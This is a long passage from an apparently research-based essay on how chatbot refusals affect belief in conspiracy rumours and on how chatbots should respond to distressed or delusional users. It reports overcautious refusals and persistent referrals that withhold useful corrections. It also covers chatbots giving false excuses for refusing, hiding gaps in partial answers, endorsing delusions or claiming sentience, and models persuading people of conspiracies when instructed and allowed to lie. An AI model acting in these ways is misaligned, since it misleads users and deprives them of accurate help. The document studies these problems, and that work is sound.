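Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. A chatbot that gave no evidence still told people their theory was false, then used stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. This resembles a refusal on moral grounds, which may call a rumour false or hurtful without explaining what is wrong with it. Such a refusal would probably lose most of the corrective effect.

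The study could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so it doesn't show that short replies work better than long ones. But the brief and informative versions did much less to build rapport than the standard one and worked about as well, which suggests that a chatbot can correct a belief without trying to win anyone over.

An ordinary user may also read only one reply. In the second study, a single message that answered the person's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. The researchers estimated that the single message kept 79% of the full effect. It did much better than the list of facts about Trump or Kirk, perhaps because it was personalized, though the two experiments covered different theories and used different models.

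The study found no reliable sign that people who had never heard the case against their theory changed their minds the most, though people who remembered earlier counterarguments as weak did change their minds somewhat less.

Trust in AI mattered more. Across three experiments, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with a drop in belief about 2 points larger, but even people with fairly low trust became about 11 points less sure of their theory. Users who distrust the company are the most likely to find a refusal suspicious, yet they would still have learned something from an answer. The source of the answer also seems to matter less than its content, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human.

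### What the irrelevant chat shows about refusals

People who talked about an unrelated subject hardly changed their minds. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, their belief fell by 1.4 points, which is roughly the change to expect when a chatbot tells someone nothing about the belief. If a refusal has no effect of its own, it should produce the same small change. The missed correction is then the gap between the two groups, which was about 7 points for the Trump theories and 13 for the theories people chose themselves.

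However, nobody in the control groups had asked a question and failed to get an answer. They had just described a conspiracy theory and then found themselves discussing pets, which looks a little like redirection. But they were following a researcher's instructions and had no reason to think that the chatbot was avoiding the subject. The irrelevant chat therefore leaves out both reactance and the inference of suppression. The full comparison has two parts:

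difference between refusing and answering = fall the answer would have caused + rise the refusal causes

Suppose an answer would lower the woman's belief by 7 points and a refusal raises it by 2. Her belief is then 9 points higher after the refusal than it would have been after the answer. If the refusal doesn't change her belief, the difference is still 7 points. Refusals can therefore leave people noticeably more convinced than answers would, even if refusals don't strengthen beliefs themselves.

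Seven points is too high an estimate for many users. These experiments selected people who already suspected a conspiracy, and someone who merely wonders about a rumour has less belief to lose. A refused user may also find a good answer elsewhere. Most of the experiments also instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory. A chatbot answering an ordinary question has no such instruction, although the version told only to inform people was just as effective.

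### When an answer does harm

The argument for refusing is that chatbots sometimes give bad answers. After Kirk's death, Gemini wrongly told participants in 34 conversations that he had not been murdered, much as Meta's chatbot had denied the attempt on Trump's life. Repetition can also lead a chatbot to accept a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which someone repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The models agreed with it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

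A chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory can raise belief in it as much as one that argues against it can lower belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, including the one in which GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, which first appeared in an earlier version of the paper in January 2026. Across the four experiments, nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie, except where the table states otherwise.

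| Model | Change when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The participants seldom seem to have noticed that anything was wrong. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against, and reported learning more from the arguments for. When a chatbot then corrected the false claims, belief fell to slightly below its starting level. But the experiment supplied that correction immediately, and people misled by a chatbot outside an experiment may never get one.

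GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the models in the table. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. That average combines the refusals with the rebuttals, so it doesn't show how the refusals affected belief. But the rebuttals show that a company can build a model that avoids promoting a false theory while still discussing it.

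These experiments show what happens when somebody deliberately turns a chatbot into a propagandist. A company's policy of refusing users' questions would not stop that, because the person giving the instructions wants the chatbot to talk. Ordinary users are more likely to encounter the false balance that FitzGerald and colleagues found on the Kennedy assassination. Even when GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, it raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A reply with false balance does something similar without anyone intending it, which suggests that it could also do some harm, though its effect might well be smaller because it also presents the established account.

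A rough calculation shows how often answers would have to go wrong for refusing to be the better policy. Suppose a good answer lowers a false belief by 7 points, a bad one raises it by 12, and a refusal leaves it alone. If a share *p* of answers is bad, the average effect of answering is:

average fall in belief = 7 × (1 − *p*) − 12 × *p*

This is positive as long as *p* is below 7/19, or about 37%. If a bad answer raised belief by 23 points, as Claude's arguments did, the limit would be 7/30, or about 23%. The least reliable model in Hedrih's report agreed with the false statement in only about 12% of replies. By this measure most chatbots should answer, although the figures come from different experiments with different kinds of people, and some users end up worse off even when the average improves.

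Some harms do not appear in such a calculation. A false statement about a named person can damage that person's reputation, as Brian Hood complained, whether or not it changes anyone's belief in a conspiracy.

Some conspiracy theories are also true. Researchers instructed the models in the debunking experiments to argue against whatever the participant believed, so the models would presumably have argued against true beliefs too. When Costello and colleagues had an AI tool check the theories people named in the persuasion experiments, it rated 91% as false and 2% as true. In the first days after an event, investigators may not yet know which theories are true. A refusal would at least avoid talking people out of a true belief, but so would an answer that explained what investigators had and hadn't established.

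### Does discussing a theory spread it?

Companies may also worry that a chatbot spreads a rumour just by discussing it. People tend to find a claim more believable if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

*Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* (Clifford and Sullivan, 2023) tested whether asking people about a conspiracy theory is enough to make them believe it. In August 2021, the researchers surveyed more than 1,000 Americans repeatedly over about a week. Some participants had to agree or disagree with conspiracy claims, such as the claim that Joe Biden was avoiding public appearances because he had dementia. Others had to choose between the same claim and an innocent explanation, such as Biden wanting the media to focus on his policies.

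Answering one question that asked only whether they agreed or disagreed with a theory made people 3.2 percentage points more likely to endorse it a week later. Across the whole survey, about 21% endorsed a theory that the researchers had not asked them about before. Answering three times had almost the same effect as answering once. People who also saw an innocent explanation did not become more likely to endorse the theory, and became about 3 points more likely to reject it.

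The evidence for this effect is mixed. An earlier, exploratory study by the same researchers found no effect of asking, and in the main experiment the two question formats had reliably different effects only when people had encountered the question once before.

If the finding holds, it gives little reason to refuse. The woman had already heard the claim that Trump staged the shooting when she asked about it, and refusing to discuss it can't undo that. A refusal leaves her with only the claim, as the agree-or-disagree question left survey respondents, whereas an answer would also give her the ordinary explanation. This is an inference from surveys, whose respondents weren't looking for an answer.

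A better reason for not volunteering rumours is that the user may not have heard them. If someone asks only what happened at the rally, a reply that lists and rebuts half a dozen conspiracy theories will introduce that person to some of them.

### When a chatbot looks biased

A refusal that looks politically biased could also weaken later corrections. The closest evidence comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the February 2026 experiment in which a warning that a chatbot was biased made it 28% less persuasive.

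The participants held misconceptions about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT, some participants read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same claim along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A third group read only that AI systems can be biased, with no direction specified, and a control group read nothing.

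| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts and a photograph of Altman | 0.86 |

The general warning made no measurable difference. After the strongest warning, 22% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who had read no warning. Those who read the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more, which suggests they were defending their side against what they now saw as an opponent.

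Nobody has tested whether a refusal has the same effect as such a warning. If it does, and the woman opposes Trump and decides that Google refused her question to protect him, she may argue with Gemini's next good answer instead of considering it. A 7-point correction would shrink to about 5 points if the loss were as large as in the experiment.

That could overstate the effect. The participants read an explicit claim of bias, with evidence, just before the conversation began. A user, however, has to infer bias from the refusal and may have forgotten it by the time she asks something else. But the impression might build up over many refusals.

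The result for the general warning suggests that the apparent direction of the bias matters, so a chatbot that declines to discuss any politician may lose less persuasiveness than one that debunks rumours about only one party.

A chatbot that argues against someone's theory can also look partisan, so answering does not remove this risk. In *Just the Facts*, some of the people the chatbot failed to persuade complained that it was not objective. But they had at least read its evidence and could object to something specific.

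## Refusing people who are distressed or delusional

The debunking experiments recruited people who believed conspiracy theories, which is not an illness. Delusions are often part of an illness, and people usually keep them even when the evidence plainly contradicts them. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* describes a woman who believed she was dead. She accepted that dead people don't usually move and talk, and that she did both, but she still believed she was dead. A factual answer will probably do much less to correct a delusion than a rumour, so less is lost by refusing to answer.

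Apart from its effect on their beliefs, a refusal may do more harm to distressed or delusional users than to others, because they are often frightened or lonely and may have confided in the chatbot for weeks. Answering them is also riskier, since a chatbot that agrees with a delusion can strengthen it. The usual compromise is to refer them to a helpline or a clinician.

### Refusal as rejection

Ni and Yang argued in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (December 2025) that abruptly ending a warm conversation is itself harmful. A user confides in a chatbot that seems to understand her, something she writes triggers a safety rule, and a scripted notice replaces the chatbot's sympathetic replies. She feels rejected or ashamed just when she most needs support, and may be less willing to seek help again from a chatbot or a person.

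Their evidence is thin. They cite an anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. They also cite earlier interviews in which users called refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling". The rest consists of analogies with therapy, where ending treatment suddenly counts as abandonment, and with attachment theory, which began as an account of infants' bonds with their carers.

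Ni and Yang propose replacing the abrupt ending with a gradual one. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. If the user then raised something it could not discuss, it would acknowledge her feelings, explain the rule in plain language and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to someone she trusts. It would attribute the restriction to its own design ("These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you"), help her plan what to do next, and invite her to come back.

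Their paper is conceptual, and they present both the harm and the remedy as hypotheses. They call for randomised trials, partly to check whether the extra steps would prolong dangerous conversations. Li and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that refusals can shame people, but the citation adds no new evidence.

*Beyond the Single Turn* gives the idea some support. Tang and colleagues interviewed 10 mental health professionals and 6 people who used chatbots for emotional support. One user said a refusal felt like "losing a friend". Another felt "kind of betrayed", despite knowing it was only a machine with safety rules. A third had remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He began to wonder what "they" would do with what he had told it, since they no longer seemed to be on his side. He suspected that he was being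 watched, which differs from the inference of suppression because he did not think anyone was hiding a fact from him.

The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. The professionals mostly favoured referring people to human care, though one said that only giving out a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

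In the survey that preceded the interviews, 32 users and 21 professionals rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07, both close to neutral, even though most of the examples came from online complaints. Neither the survey nor the interviews measured belief.

### After a referral

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues asked 53 American adults what they did after turning to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline, not even those whose chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew frustrated with the repeated recommendations and went to sleep.

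But 60% did something else that crisis specialists would encourage. They used a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend or relative (18%). Only four people had been actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, so the absence of helpline calls is less surprising. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the referrals changed what anyone did. Respondents also came through a mental health charity and answered questions about a single memorable conversation, which 79% had found satisfying.

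Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when users turn down such referrals. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

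Every conversation included a referral to outside help, almost always in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help as soon as the user declined it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the user had declined ten times. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support.

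Few of these replies resembled the abrupt ending that Ni and Yang describe. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies after the user declined help. However, Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra safety layers that consumer apps may add, such as filters that could cut a conversation short.

Of the chatbots' 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what stood in the way. One user in *Beyond the Single Turn* was wary of the American crisis line because a call might bring the police to her door. Repeating the number would not address that worry, but asking about it might.

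### What clinicians advise

Clinicians try to avoid both agreeing with a delusion and arguing directly against it. Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded five psychiatrists in Rome meeting 14 newly admitted patients. The psychiatrists asked 127 times what the patient believed and why. They questioned the belief 117 times, by challenging it or suggesting other explanations, and this sometimes made patients defensive. When one psychiatrist asked whether there was the slightest chance of a mistake, the patient answered, "I am not wrong at all."

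Avoiding the subject can also do harm. Zangrilli and colleagues describe an earlier study of outpatient appointments in which patients kept trying to talk about their delusions and psychiatrists tended to avoid the topic, which made it harder to engage the patients in treatment. This is the closest clinical parallel to a chatbot changing the subject. But the study reports harm to the relationship between patient and psychiatrist, and we can't tell from the recordings in Rome whether any approach made a delusion stronger.

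*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) gives an example of a safer exchange in which the chatbot acknowledges the person's distress, does not endorse the false belief, offers another explanation and encourages the person to seek human help. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* suggests linking symptoms to stress, for instance by explaining that the strain of a divorce can cause breathing difficulties.

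Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his phone is sending him coded threats. Following this advice, the chatbot might say that this sounds frightening, that it sees no sign that the messages are aimed at him, and that lack of sleep can make coincidences feel significant. It could then ask whether he could talk today to someone he trusts. This reply discusses the delusion without confirming it.

Much of this advice rests on experience. Cottrill, Bond and colleagues (2021) updated guidelines for the public in *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis*. They had professionals, patients and carers vote on 515 statements and kept the 325 that at least 80% of each panel endorsed. They describe this method as suited to questions that researchers can't easily settle by experiment.

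*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports a case in which clinicians followed this approach. A 19-year-old man with psychosis was spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip his medication. His clinicians asked about the relationship and told him they were worried that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but they did not debate whether Noah was right. His delusions weakened over about three months. However, he had also switched to long-acting injections, which may well explain the improvement.

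His clinicians kept in contact with him while helping him cut back on the chatbot. The advice to maintain contact therefore doesn't mean a chatbot should keep a delusional user talking indefinitely.

### What chatbots do with delusional users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that in August 2025 OpenAI described changes to make ChatGPT more empathic, direct people to real-world help, and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed at risk of physical harm. Ni and Yang write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all direct users to crisis services and forbid replies that may encourage self-harm. These measures fit the clinical advice to attend to distress and involve other people. But a rule about self-harm doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer someone who thinks his phone is threatening him.

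For *The Psychogenic Machine*, Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 test conversations in which a user's delusion escalates. They scored separately whether a model confirmed the delusion, enabled harm and offered a safety intervention, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, found that kind of split. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a man who drifts from worries about privacy into psychosis. These are the results for five of the models:

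| Model | Day it first raised a possible mental health problem | Days on which it advised him to limit or stop using chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for reacting too soon. On the third day, the man had only said that he was sleeping badly and worrying about being watched through his devices, and had reasonably asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence their habits. If a chatbot responds mainly by telling him to stop using it and see a professional, he may conclude that a technology company is dodging a question about technology companies. He seems most likely to infer suppression here, because he already believes such companies are watching him. But the man's messages were scripted,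 so the test can't show how a real user would have reacted.

GPT-5.1 was also faulted for recognising the illness without advising the man to step back from the chatbot, which had become part of his delusion. Claude Opus 4.5 combined that advice with emotional support, which is closer to what clinicians recommend. Raters often disagreed, however, about how supportive the replies were.

Newer models do better in some respects. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of real conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions and let current models write the next reply. It counted how often the models did things such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6% of the replies tested, GPT-4o in 50.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. The original chatbots had done so in 86.2%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers deliberately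 picked passages where something had gone wrong.

Longer conversations also made chatbots less likely to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The failure rate rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added another 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Safety tests that use short conversations may therefore miss failures that affect the people who talk to chatbots the most.

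### Does refusing or continuing strengthen a delusion?

The case against continuing these conversations comes mainly from ones that ended badly. Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who had suffered psychological harm. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's flattery and false statements to produce delusional ideas.

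That account is plausible but unproven. The 19 logs came from people selected because they had been harmed, with no similar users for comparison. Someone who is becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

The evidence that refusal strengthens delusions is even weaker. No published study appears to have measured how firmly people held a delusion before and after a chatbot refused them. The interviews recorded distress, and sometimes withdrawal or a switch to another chatbot. The experiments on social exclusion measured conspiracy belief, not delusions.

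The closest evidence comes from the same 19 logs, in which many of the users feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot. Moore, Anthis and colleagues thought this fear fuelled delusions about AI developers. One user came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide. If a safety rule suddenly changed the chatbot's voice, someone with that belief could take the change as proof that the company had silenced a friend. However, the researchers were describing a fear of erasure and did not compare conversations with and without refusals.

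The risks of agreeing with a delusion are better documented than the risks of declining to, though neither body of evidence establishes causation. The evidence supports refusing to confirm the belief, but it gives much less support to ending the conversation before the user has somewhere else to get help.

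## Which parts of a refusal's wording reduce the effect

Nobody has tested how the wording of a chatbot's refusal affects belief in a disputed claim. Researchers have tested several parts of that wording separately, mostly in requests, health messages and rejections between people. Some parts affect reactance, others affect whether users infer that the claim is being suppressed, and only a few address the missed chance to correct it.

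### The stated reason

Giving a reason makes an occasional refusal less irritating, as Nahar and colleagues found, but its main use is against suspicion. Whether it works depends on who else would give the same reason. The likelihood ratio can be extended to include it:

ratio for the refusal with its reason = ratio for the refusal × (chance of this reason if the claim is true / chance of this reason if it is false)

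Suppose the woman who asked whether Trump staged the shooting starts out thinking there is a 10% chance he did, and thinks a refusal is twice as likely if he did. If the refusal includes a reason that a refusing company would give half as often when the claim was true as when it was false, the combined ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and her belief stays at 10%. If the company would give the reason equally often either way, the ratio is still 2 and her belief rises to 18%, the same as if the refusal had included no reason.

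A suspicious user should find a specific claim of inability the easiest to believe, because a company with something to hide would be taking a risk by giving an excuse she could easily check. If the chatbot replies that its information ends before the shooting, for example, she can ask about other events from that month. She will have reason to doubt the claim if the chatbot knows who won a football match the following week. A vague claim, such as "I sometimes make mistakes", is less useful because it also applies to every subject the chatbot does discuss.

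The user will probably believe a company rule exists, since the chatbot has just followed it, but her suspicion then shifts to whoever wrote the rule. A company protecting Trump would have a rule too, so the reply has to add that the rule also covers rumours that would embarrass his opponents. An official-sounding purpose may not be enough, since redactions still raised suspicion about Flight 800 when a note attributed them to national security.

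A moral objection is the least effective wording for reducing suspicion. The woman may accept that the chatbot's makers disapprove of rumours about an attempted murder. But she learns nothing from this about what happened, and people running a cover-up would also find it useful to express disapproval.

This ranking is theoretical, because no experiment has asked suspicious users which reasons they believe. It might also tempt a company to claim inability every time. Giving a false reason is dishonest, which is enough to rule it out, and it strengthens users' suspicion if they discover it. Suppose the woman catches the chatbot giving a false excuse, and thinks a refusing company would do that 30% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The excuse is then six times as likely if the claim is true. Multiplying by the refusal's own ratio of 2 gives a combined ratio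 of 12, which raises her belief from 10% to 57%.

A language model can give a false reason for refusing without anyone intending it, as GPT-4.1 did when it cited an article's length. To prevent this, companies would have to give the model the real reason for a refusal and train it to say when the reason is unknown. Adding a date to the reason would also help with recent events, because users could see when "reports are still coming in" was no longer true.

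### Tone and moral judgement

Tone affects reactance. In the experiments Petrova describes, the more threatening messages used phrases such as "must" and "have to", sweeping claims, exclamation marks and explicit statements that the reader had no choice, while the milder versions used "could" or "consider". However, the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted to it, so deleting a "must" from a refusal may achieve little if the tone is still scolding.

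*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) tested shaming language on 25,718 people in 89 countries. Participants read a supportive message about keeping their distance that emphasised their own choice, a forceful and shaming one, or no message. Feelings of defiance averaged 2.54 after the supportive message and 2.79 after the shaming one, a standardised effect of about 0.16. The group that read no message also averaged 2.79, so the supportive message seems to have reduced feelings of defiance, while the shaming one did not increase them.

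Neither message changed how much people intended to keep their distance over the next week or the next six months. Most participants already approved of social distancing and felt little defiance, which left little room for improvement. Still, the result fits the rest of the research on reactance, in which wording affects feelings more than behaviour. Removing the moral judgement from a refusal would probably make a user slightly less defiant, but there is little reason to expect that this alone would change her belief. Politeness has the same limit, although it clearly reduced anger in *Polite But Boring?*.

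A refusal that expresses sympathy can also convey moral judgement. Li and colleagues found that some refusals expressing concern for people who asked about violent or sexual crimes mentioned the user's "strong urges" or implied a mental illness. They consider this about as judgemental as open criticism. A chatbot would do something similar with a conspiracy question if it expressed concern about why the woman distrusts the news.

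Jokes are risky too. In the vaccine experiment in *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, half of the posts included a joke comparing the vaccine to an arcade ball pit. People who found the post funnier felt less reactance. But the joke also increased reactance independently of how funny people found it, and this increase was nearly twice as large as the reduction. Richards and colleagues suspect the joke seemed flippant and disrespectful to people with doubts about vaccines.

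### Apologies

An apology may make a refusal hurt more. In *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017) asked 1,096 people to write what they considered a good way to turn someone down. The four scenarios included a colleague who wanted to join a lunch group and a roommate who wanted to keep living together. About 39% of the replies contained an apology. Raters who imagined receiving the replies expected to feel more hurt by those with an apology, with a standardised effect of 0.35 across the four scenarios, though there was no difference for turning down a date.

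Replies with apologies might have been worse in other ways, since the writers chose whether to apologise. So Freedman and colleagues also ran experiments in which 355 people were rejected face to face, with or without an apology. Those who got an apology behaved more aggressively. In a further study with 426 people, an apology made participants feel more obliged to express forgiveness but did not make them feel more forgiving.

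*Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* attributes this to a loss of control. People are expected to answer an apology with a reply like "that's okay", so someone refused with an apology must also pretend not to mind. This is close to reactance, since it takes away another choice.

Users may feel no such obligation to a chatbot, so an apology may be a harmless formality. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares chatbot apologies, but for errors and bias, where the chatbot has done something wrong. On present evidence, dropping the apology from refusals, as some newer models have, probably does little harm, because an apology doesn't reduce suspicion or supply the missing correction.

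### Telling users they are free to look further

If reactance is an urge to restore a freedom, reminding people that they still have that freedom should help. Most of the evidence comes from studies of a technique for getting people to agree to requests. Someone asks a stranger for bus fare, for instance, and adds, "But you are free to accept or refuse."

Christopher Carpenter, a communication professor at Western Illinois University, pooled 42 studies of the technique, covering more than 22,000 people, in a 2013 meta-analysis. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, the added words doubled the chance that people would agree. Vice reported that the meta-analysis showed the technique was so effective that it might make most others unnecessary.

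A later preregistered meta-analysis makes that result look much less certain. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found an average standardised effect of 0.44, which is nearly medium. But they judged only seven of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. That interval includes zero and extends almost to the overall average, so these seven studies don't establish whether the phrase works.

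Fillon and colleagues also estimated that studies like these should find an effect 6% of the time, barely above the 5% expected by chance. This suggests that journals mostly published studies that found an effect. The technique worked best face to face, which is another reason to expect a weaker effect in a chat window.

*Polite But Boring?* cites a comparison by Carpenter and Pascual, who found that people felt less threatened by a direct request followed by "but you are free" than by a direct or polite request alone, and agreed to it more often. If that result holds, explicitly reminding people that they have a choice could reduce their sense of threat more than ordinary politeness does.

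Other researchers have ended persuasive messages with a reminder, which they call a restoration postscript. *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure* tested messages about recycling on 143 people. A forceful message backfired, leaving readers with less favourable attitudes to recycling than a control group. A postscript helped after the forceful message but not after a mild one. Bessarabova warns in *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure* that adding a postscript to a mild message might even make it less persuasive. Perhaps it makes readers think about a threat they hadn't noticed.

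A bare refusal contains no orders, so it is closer to the mild message, and adding "you're free to look into this yourself" may make no difference. There is more for this reminder to counteract when the refusal includes a moral objection, but a company could leave out the objection instead.

Restoring a freedom may also not remove reactance. *When reactance effects persist despite restoration of freedom* reports two experiments with 96 German secondary school students who could choose one of four records as a present, then found two of them unavailable. Some effects of the restriction persisted after it was lifted. Bessarabova's results, however, suggest that reactance may fade with time anyway.

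These experiments measured whether people agreed to a request, supported a behaviour or found a record attractive, not whether they believed a disputed claim. Reminding a suspicious user that she has a choice doesn't explain why the chatbot refused. It might also encourage her to search where the claim's supporters dominate, unless the reply suggests where to start.

### Facts and links

Of these components, only a summary of what investigators know directly makes up for the missed correction. It also reduces suspicion because the refusal withholds less. The debunking experiments strongly support including one. A single message that answered people's own reasons kept about four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation, while the general list of facts about the attempt on Trump's life did far less. The summary therefore has to address the claim the user raised. Two sentences on why investigators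 don't think the shooting was staged would probably do more to correct the belief than a page about the rally.

Many refusals offer help without giving any. Li and colleagues counted refusals that supplied a safer alternative but did not record whether the alternative was useful. For example, an offer to discuss the history of presidential security would not change the woman's belief about the shooting.

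A summary can fail because it is wrong, or because the chatbot hedges it so heavily that the user ignores it. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model's answers and less reliant on them. That is useful when the model is unsure, but hedging a well-established fact weakens the correction. A chatbot can avoid this by stating firmly what investigators have established and expressing uncertainty only about what they haven't, such as a gunman's motive.

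A link is more useful alongside a summary than in place of one. It lets the user check the summary, which may reassure her that nobody is trying to keep the subject from her. But the evidence that links correct false beliefs is weak. Searching for false stories made people more likely to believe them, and the students in Chen and Yang's study mostly ignored newsletters that told them where to find foreign news. Linking to a particular page that answers the question spares the user the search, but she may still ignore the link, and if she distrusts the government she may dismiss an official report without opening it.

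### The same rule for similar questions

A user judges a refusal partly by how the chatbot has treated other questions, so no wording can make up for inconsistency. If the chatbot debunks rumours about one party but refuses to discuss rumours about the other, the refusal looks like an attempt to protect the second party. This rests mainly on the arithmetic of likelihood ratios and on the experiment in which a warning of partisan bias made a chatbot less persuasive but a general warning of bias did not.

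A company can be consistent by refusing to discuss any political rumour or by answering every one, but only answering every one avoids missed corrections. Suppose a chatbot debunks nine of ten false rumours and refuses to discuss the tenth. In the earlier example, a selective refusal raised a user's belief from 10% to 31%. Refusing all ten would prevent that 21-point rise, but if each of the nine answers lowered belief by 7 points, the company would also lose 63 points of correction in total.

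Companies may also struggle to keep a promise that their chatbot will refuse consistently. Language models sometimes refuse a request once and accept it the next time, as GPT-4.1 did with Wikipedia articles. If a chatbot says it never discusses political shootings and then discusses one, its stated rule looks like another false excuse. Until a company has tested how reliably its model follows a rule, it would be better for a refusal to address only the question the user asked.

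### Partial answers, hidden and open

Users in Zheng and colleagues' study liked partial answers much better than other refusals. The partial answers they rated were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge creates "an illusion of compliance". The paper's abstract instead describes these answers as general information "without actionable details", which sounds like telling someone how explosives work in principle but not how to make them.

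Zheng and colleagues compare partial answers to the tact people use when a plain no would strain a relationship. Someone asked for an opinion of a friend's terrible novel may talk about its interesting setting. The friend can usually guess what that means, but a chatbot user has no shared history with the chatbot to guess from. Zheng and colleagues also recommend partial answers as a way to respect users' autonomy. That is hard to accept when users don't know anything is missing, because they can't decide to look for it elsewhere.

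A vague answer to a question about a rumour, such as "Many theories about the shooting circulate online", also leaves out the correction, even though giving it would not be dangerous. Because the reply looks like an answer, the woman may stop searching. If she later finds a website that discusses the theory in detail, she may remember the chatbot as having no argument against it.

Zheng and colleagues did not test an open partial answer, which would give all the facts it safely could and then state what it had left out and why. They tested explained refusals that gave only a reason and partial answers that gave only some information, so nobody knows how users would rate a response that combined the two.

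Telling users that an answer leaves something out probably makes them more suspicious. In the redaction experiments, visible gaps raised suspicion even when the documents contained all the evidence. But when the gaps came with an official reason, readers were still less inclined to believe in a conspiracy than people who had read no documents. If chatbot answers work the same way, an openly partial answer should correct a belief less than a complete answer but more than a refusal.

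Hiding the gap avoids that effect only while nobody notices. Suppose an acknowledged gap raises belief by 2 points in everyone who reads the answer, while a hidden one raises it by 10 points in those who discover it. Hiding the gap then does more harm on average if more than one user in five finds it. These numbers are invented, but users could plausibly discover a hidden gap. A user can put the same question to a second chatbot in a minute, and the David Mayer block went from one Reddit post to international news within days.

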